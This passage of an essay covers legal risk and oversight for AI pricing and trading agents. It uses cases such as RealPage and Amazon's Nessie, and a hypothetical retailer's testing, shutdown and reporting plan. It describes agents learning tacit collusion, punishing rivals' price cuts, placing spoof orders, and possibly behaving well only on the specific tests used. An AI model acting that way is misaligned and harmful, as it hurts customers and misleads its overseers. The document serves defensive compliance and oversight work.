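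In the RealPage case, a landlord recognized the legal issue and liked the product anyway. The Justice Department's complaint quotes the landlord as saying "I always liked this product" because it used other subscribers' private data to suggest rents, and adding, "That's classic price fixing". The complaint also quotes a RealPage executive who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" instead of competing. The government selected these quotations from internal documents, and the case ended in a settlement. If the quotations are fair, training would not have helped much, since the landlord already understood what it would teach.

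In a 2023 lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon expected one of its pricing algorithms to affect competitors' prices. According to the agency, a secret project called Nessie predicted which products other shops would reprice if Amazon raised its own price, then raised those prices and kept them high when the others followed. The agency put the extra profit at more than $1 billion. It also alleged that Amazon switched the algorithm off at times of heavy public attention, such as Prime Day sales, and later switched it back on. Amazon answered that the project was meant to stop its price matching from producing unsustainably low prices, that it didn't work as intended, and that the company had scrapped it years earlier.

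If the agency is right, people at Amazon could predict competitors' responses, measure the profit and turn the algorithm off whenever they liked. A company that wanted to detect collusion would need much the same abilities. Whether it uses them depends on who decides and what that person would lose if the algorithm were turned off.

### A division of work for a mid-sized retailer

A hypothetical retailer has 80 branches, one pricing agent and no model-risk department. Two of its three data scientists built the agent. It also has a pricing manager with a small team, a finance department, a compliance officer who reports to the company's lawyer, and an outside firm that does the internal audits. The agent sets prices every night and chooses which customers receive discounts. A new version is released about once a month.

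The working days below are rough guesses that assume the software for each test already exists:

| Check | Who runs it | When | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data the agent and its vendors receive, in use and in training | Compliance officer, with the pricing manager | Before launch, at every change and at least yearly | 4 |
| How the frozen policy responds when a rival cuts or raises its price | The data scientist who did not build the agent | Every new version, before release | 24 |
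| Whether the agent passes up profit, using small random price changes | Finance analyst | Quarterly | 12 |
| Whether margins rose only at branches with competitors nearby | Finance analyst | Quarterly | 4 |
| Who receives discounts, compared between groups | The same data scientist, with the compliance officer | Twice a year | 6 |
| Complaints about unfair or unequal prices | Customer service collects them, compliance officer reads them | Monthly | 6 |
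| Whether the other checks work | Outside auditor | Yearly | 10 |

The total is 66 days, or about 30% of one full-time job. That is a real cost for a company of this size, but it is small compared with the profit that would justify having the agent.

The finance analyst runs two of the checks because finance knows what each product costs and doesn't receive a bonus for high margins. Nobody whose pay depends on the agent's profit should be able to dismiss a bad result on their own. The third data scientist is a weaker safeguard, since that person has lunch with the two who built the agent. The auditor can compensate by adding an agent programmed to punish price cuts, without telling the data scientist, and seeing whether the test catches it. If it doesn't, even a year of clean results is very weak evidence that the company's own agent is acting legally.

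All the results go to the compliance officer, who keeps them in one file with the version of the agent that produced them. This fixes Glad's problem that no one has the full picture. A strong response to price cuts might be an accident, and so might a rise in margins at branches with competitors, but both in the same month are reason enough for a meeting. The officer needs enough training to read the results, and the right to take them to the board's audit committee without asking the pricing director first. Even if the officer raises nothing, the committee should get a yearly summary and a list of open problems, with an owner and a due date for each; Two Sigma's weaknesses would have been on four of these lists.

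The pricing manager, the compliance officer and the on-call data scientist should each be able to stop the agent without anyone's permission. If there is evidence that the agent uses competitors' confidential data, one of them should stop it the same day. After one bad price test, the company should hold back the new version and conduct a review within a week. Both the pricing manager and the compliance officer should have to agree before the agent is restarted. If they disagree, the chief executive should decide in writing, and the audit committee should see the reasons.

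The retailer also has to decide in advance how to set prices once the agent is off. If the agent had settled at $10 and the system leaves the last price in place, customers will still pay $10. The pricing manager should keep a simple replacement ready that sets prices from the company's own costs and sales, and the data scientist should save the agent and its logs before anyone changes them.

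## Does finding out help or hurt the company?

A company that tests its agent may create written evidence against itself. It will usually still be better off than if it had never looked, provided it acts quickly on a bad result. It may be worse off if it reads the result and leaves the agent running, especially if the conduct falls in an area of law where knowledge matters more.

### The case against looking

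Suppose a data scientist at the umbrella shop tests the frozen policy with a rival's price of $8, and it charges $6 for three days. The shop now has a dated test result and an email with the subject line "it punishes them for discounting". If customers sue, their lawyers can demand both and show them to a jury.

The manager also loses an excuse once the test shows her what the agent does. Before the test, she couldn't have meant the agent to punish a rival, because she didn't know that it would. If she leaves it running afterward, a prosecutor can argue that she meant it to.

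The result may also be suspicious without being illegal, since tacit collusion is mostly lawful. The shop would then have evidence that looks like collusion, but no duty to report it and no rule about what to do next.

Most of the evidence exists whether or not anyone runs a test, so the worry about records is weaker than it seems. Glad expects software to leave a longer trail than a traditional cartel, since every query to an LLM pricing assistant leaves a log and every change of settings has a timestamp. If the shop has saved its agent's policy, the customers' expert could run it and get the same result as the data scientist, but by then the shop would have earned the suspicious profits for longer.

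### What knowledge changes

When two separate pricing agents learn to keep prices high, finding out changes the legal position less than one might expect, because even deliberately keeping a price high is mostly lawful if the companies have not agreed to do it. The data scientist's email would be embarrassing, but the investigation would also show that the agent read only public prices and that nobody had contacted the rival.

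Knowledge matters more when competitors share a tool, as the travel agencies in *Eturas* did. A company that learns how its vendor uses rivals' data can no longer say it was unaware, but it can object to the vendor, stop following the recommendations or go to the authorities. American courts similarly expect a company that wants to leave a conspiracy to take a clear step, such as reporting it or telling the other members it is leaving.

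The argument against finding out is strongest for spoofing in American futures markets, because spoofing requires intent to cancel the orders. An agent may have placed fake orders for six months without any person intending to cancel them. If a supervisor reads the test result and lets the agent keep trading, prosecutors have someone whose intent they can try to prove. But the supervisor can avoid this by switching the agent off.

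Where disparate impact law still applies, a lender that never looked for a disparity is just as liable as one that knew about it. Knowledge can increase punitive damages under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because courts consider how far the violation was intentional. But it doesn't automatically turn disparate impact into disparate treatment. In a 1979 case on hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished between adopting a rule because it harms a group and adopting it despite knowing that it will.

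### When ignorance counts as knowledge

American courts sometimes treat people who avoid the truth as if they knew it. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the rule from criminal law. The person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness is not enough.

A shop that has never thought of testing its agent doesn't meet that standard. A manager who hears from an engineer that the agent seems to retaliate, and then cancels the test, comes much closer. The message cancelling the test would also look worse to a jury than most test results. But this rule can only substitute for knowledge, so it can't turn two shops that never agreed on anything into conspirators.

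Some duties have a lower threshold. FINRA requires the brokers it oversees to report a serious violation within 30 days of when they concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that it occurred. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority wrote in March 2026 that businesses remain responsible for prices shaped by AI and must take active steps to understand and test their systems, according to Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026).

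Directors have their own reason to want tests. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the board of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Pricing law may be as central to a retailer that sets every price with an agent as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. These suits are hard to win because shareholders must show bad faith. The duty to monitor also concerns violations of law, so lawful tacit collusion would not be enough. But directors who learn of a violation can't defend leaving it alone by saying it was profitable.

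### Leniency for the first to confess

A company that has joined a criminal price-fixing conspiracy can escape prosecution by being the first to report it. The Justice Department's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, describes two routes:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| What the department already has | No investigation, and no information about the conduct from anyone else | Possibly an investigation, but not yet evidence likely to convict the applicant |
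| Extra condition | None | The applicant is first to qualify, and leniency would not be unfair to others |
| Current staff who cooperate | The department will not charge them | The department decides whether to protect them |

On either route, the company must report the conduct promptly after discovering it, confess as a company, cooperate throughout, and try to repay the victims and improve its compliance programme. It must not have forced anyone else to take part or clearly been the leader or originator of the conduct.

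The reward for reporting first is large, because a convicted company faces a fine of up to $100 million and an individual up to ten years in prison, according to Morrison Foerster. Conspirators also normally owe customers three times the damage caused by the whole conspiracy, but under a 2004 statute a leniency recipient that cooperates with the victims owes only the actual damage from its own sales. A company that reports second gets much less, because the Justice Department won't decline to prosecute a company that reports itself but doesn't meet the leniency conditions.

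A company can hold its place in line for leniency with a marker before it has proved anything. To get one, its lawyer must tell the department that the company has found some information indicating a criminal antitrust violation, describe the general nature of the conduct, identify the product or industry and name the client. While the company holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy. The company then gathers evidence until it qualifies for a conditional leniency letter. The department normally issues the final letter after any prosecutions have ended.

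The department generally considers the company to have discovered the conduct on the day its board or a company lawyer first hears of it. The company may take a short time to investigate and confirm the facts, but it has to show that it acted promptly. If a test result sits in a lawyer's inbox for three months, the company could therefore lose leniency.

Leniency doesn't suit the original umbrella shop, because the shop would have to confess to a conspiracy and, as far as anyone knows, it never joined one. Leniency is more relevant to a retailer that follows up its test by checking the vendor's contract, then finds emails in which its staff discuss how the software uses competitors' confidential prices.

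### A second race, against the company's own staff

Since July 2025, employees have had a financial reason to reach the department before their employer does. The Whistleblower Rewards Program pays them 15 to 30% of the money collected if they voluntarily provide original information that leads to at least $1 million in criminal fines or other recoveries. The department runs the program with the Postal Service, so the crime must affect the mail, but this requirement is easy to meet. Glad said in *Keynote at the Global Competition Review Cartels* that the conspirators in the first case met it because they had mailed car titles.

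That case led to a $1 million award in January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, EBLOCK, an online used-car auction company, bought another auction platform in November 2020. Employees there were rigging bids with a second company and had commissioned software that placed fake bids under the names of real dealers. EBLOCK did not act immediately to end this, and agreed to a $3.28 million fine in a deal that postponed prosecution. McDermott's *DOJ, USPS bring first charges under whistleblower program* adds that EBLOCK detected the conduct in January 2021 and tried to stop it, but the employees secretly continued until February 2022.

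Glad describes the rewards programme as a second race alongside leniency, in which insiders compete against their company. Once an employee has reported the conspiracy, the department has information from another source, so the company can no longer get Type A leniency and its staff lose their guaranteed protection. The company may still get Type B leniency, but only until prosecutors have enough evidence against it.

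Suppose twelve people know about a conspiracy, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it each week. After one week, the chance that someone has reported it is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11%. If the company spends six weeks discussing it in committee, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99⁷², or 52%. The company can't safely try to delay its employees' reports, because federal law prohibits retaliation against those who report criminal antitrust violations.

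The rewards programme has the same limit as leniency. If an agent learned to collude without any agreement, there is no criminal fine for the employee to share. But the employee who saw the test may not know that and could report it anyway.

### A trading firm may have to report itself

A firm that trades in the EU can't avoid creating a record. The Market Abuse Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014*, 2014) requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes trades to have systems that detect and report suspicious orders. ESMA's *Persons professionally arranging or executing transactions* (2022) confirms that the rule covers firms that trade with their own money. It can also cover a manufacturer with a trading desk that hedges its costs.

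The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) sets out the detailed rules. A firm doesn't have to report every alert, only suspicions that are reasonable and based on facts. It must report these without delay and can't wait to collect more examples. For five years, it must also keep its analysis of the orders it examined and its reasons for reporting them or not, and show these to the regulator on request.

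A failed test in a simulator doesn't itself trigger the duty to report, since no real order reached a market. But it gives the firm a reason to search its log, and the rules expressly cover past orders that become suspicious because of later information. If the search finds that the agent placed and cancelled 500-contract orders in March as it did in the simulator, the firm probably has to report them and explain the delay.

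The firm must not reveal the report to the person it concerns, or to anyone else who doesn't need to know. If the report names the trader responsible for the agent, compliance staff have to stop the agent without telling that trader about the report. They can truthfully say that the agent failed a test.

A regulator may still catch a company that doesn't check its own agent. The FCA's *Market Watch 67* (2021) says that the British regulator received about 150 million order-book messages a day from share-trading venues and ran detection software on them. The software flagged a trading firm whose algorithms may have been unduly influencing the market. The firm adjusted the algorithm and its controls, and the FCA took no enforcement action. The FCA did take action against a hedge-fund manager, Corrado Abbattista, who had placed large orders that he did not intend to execute. The two cases suggest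 that the FCA may be gentler with a poorly designed algorithm than with deliberate deception, but the FCA gives too few details about the firm's case to show how serious the trading was.

American prosecutors rely more on rewards. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy to encourage companies to report their own crimes. The policy covers market manipulation but not antitrust. Sidley's *Don’t Wait* (2026) reports that the head of the department's Criminal Division urged companies to come forward before they finish their internal investigations. The department's fraud division is also planning a whistleblower programme, according to Appel's *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (2026).

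### Which lending tests stay private

American lenders have a protection that pricing and trading firms lack. The CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, part of Regulation B, bars government agencies and applicants from using the results of a qualifying self-test to prove a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. To qualify, a test must be voluntary, be designed specifically to check compliance with the Act, and produce information that the lender couldn't get from its existing records. The standard example is sending invented applicants to apply for loans.

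The rule was written for tests of people, so its application to some tests of an agent is a matter of judgment:

| Test of a lending agent | Is the result protected? |
|---|---|
| Invented applications that differ only in race | Probably |
| Real applications with the race changed | Unclear, because the answers are new but the applications come from the lender's files |
| Approval rates or a regression for past applicants | No |
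| A search for a fairer model, using past loans | Probably not |
| Yearly tests under a settlement such as Earnest's | No, because they aren't voluntary |

The privilege therefore covers tests for disparate treatment better than tests for disparate impact, which mostly analyse past loans. It also doesn't apply to a suit brought only under a state's fair-lending law, and states are now among the most likely to sue over gaps in approval rates.

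A lender keeps the privilege only if it fixes what it finds. When a test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must identify the policy that probably caused it, estimate how far the problem extends and take steps to correct it. If the test identifies a real applicant whom the agent wrongly refused, the lender may have to offer the loan and pay compensation, but it doesn't have to search its old files for other such applicants. Taking these steps doesn't count as admitting that a violation occurred.

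The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily shows the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, or uses them to defend itself. So it can't show a court its good results and keep the bad ones private. The privilege doesn't cover the fact that the lender ran a test, the method it used or the dates.

### What a lawyer can keep confidential

Any company can also use lawyer-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. If the data scientist writes to the company's lawyer to get advice on the price test, that message is normally protected, but the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn* (1981) that the facts in it are not. Opponents can still demand the agent's logs and saved policy, and can ask the data scientist under oath how the agent responds to a price of $8. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary email doesn't make it privileged.

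American courts separately protect material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. This protection can cover a repeat test a lawyer orders after the first alarming result, but probably not the test the company runs before every release. In 2020 a court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though lawyers had directed the work. The court's reason was that the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business purposes. In the EU, a company's messages to its own staff lawyers aren't protected in the Commission's competition investigations, so a company there may want to use an outside lawyer.

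Privilege also has a drawback, since a company usually can't tell a jury about a test that cleared its agent while withholding the rest of the file. A company would do better to treat routine tests as ordinary business records and bring in a lawyer when one reveals a problem. Staff should describe results accurately, in words they could defend in court. "The agent cut its price by 20% after a 10% cut" is better than "it punishes them", because the first describes what the test measured. But Goodwin warns against software that scrubs messages to hide illegal conduct, since the software could itself suggest guilt if it were found.

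### The first week

For example, at the retailer with 80 branches, the data scientist finds on Monday morning that the latest version of the agent responds to a competitor's 10% price cut with a 20% cut that lasts a week, far more than profit-seeking would explain. The version already in use does the same.

The retailer first switches off learning so the policy stops changing, then moves to its simple replacement prices. If it can't replace the agent everywhere at once, it can require a person to approve prices at branches with nearby competitors. A false alarm wouldn't cost much. If the agent adds $1 million a year to profit, a week without it costs about $19,000.

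The same day, the data scientist saves the policy, its earlier versions, the reward formula, the training log, and the agent's inputs and prices. For an LLM agent, the retailer also needs the instructions, stored notes, shared files and exact model version. Someone has to suspend automatic deletion, which might otherwise erase the oldest logs that night. A digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, lets the retailer show later that nobody altered the file. If a vendor hosts the model, the retailer asks the vendor in writing to keep the version the agent used.

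The compliance officer also calls a lawyer on Monday, in case the retailer needs a marker. By Wednesday, someone who had no part in the first test, ideally an outside economist working for the lawyer, repeats it on a copy of the saved policy. This person looks for errors in the code, tries other price cuts and checks whether the result depends on a doubtful guess about the competitor's costs. Nobody should ask the competitor whether its agent does the same, because that call could create the contact between competitors that had been missing.

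On Thursday the lawyer reviews the data map, the vendor's contract and the messages of the people who chose the agent. If the lawyer finds no contact with competitors and none of their confidential data, there is probably nothing to report, and the retailer can change the agent and keep the file. If the vendor pools competitors' data and the messages suggest that staff relied on the pooling to keep prices up, the lawyer should consider asking for a marker that day. Morrison Foerster reports that in September Glad advised companies to ask for one at the first sign of wrongdoing, before finishing an investigation.

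Glad has an interest in early reports, so a company should weigh that advice before following it. A company that requests a marker gives prosecutors its name and tells them what it may have done. If the conduct was a lawful accident, the company has drawn attention to itself for nothing. A marker in Washington also doesn't hold the company's place with the European Commission, which has its own leniency programme.

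A trading firm or a lender would follow a similar order but might have to move faster on one step. An EU trading firm that has a reasonable suspicion on Tuesday can't wait until Thursday to report it. A lender that wants to keep its self-test privilege needs a plan for fixing the problem and a way to show progress.

### Why retraining comes last

Retraining the agent, which may be an engineer's first instinct, could destroy the evidence. In the umbrella agent's table, each update replaces a tenth of the old estimate, so after 20 updates only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the original number is left in a cell. If nobody saved a copy, the company can no longer show what the agent would have done, repeat the test or find out when the behaviour began.

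Together with the training log, the lost policy might have helped the company by showing that the agent found the strategy without anyone programming it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, even if the investigation hasn't started. An engineer who only wanted to fix the agent wouldn't be guilty of that crime, but would have to explain the timing.

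Retraining doesn't guarantee a lawful agent either. If the reward and the market are the same, the new version may learn the same strategy again, just as the simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues recovered most of their lost profit after changing partners. The new version can also learn the strategy from old data. If the retailer trains it on a year of logs in which every price cut led to a price war, it will learn that price cuts lose money.

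The retailer therefore has to treat the retrained agent as a new one. Most trading firms in the FCA's review had a clear definition of a material change to an algorithm, and retraining after a failed test should meet any sensible definition. The new tests should include price cuts that the engineers didn't use while fixing the agent, since it may have learned to behave well only in response to the cuts they used. The tests should also cover other conduct, because an agent that no longer profits from punishing competitors may start charging more to customers who can't easily shop elsewhere, and those customers may be concentrated in one protected group.

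EBLOCK's bid rigging continued for 13 months after the company first tried to stop it. Its employees were hiding what they did, but an agent's relearned strategy could go unnoticed without any concealment if nobody tests the agent again. If the retailer switches learning back on, it should repeat the price test every week for the first few months.
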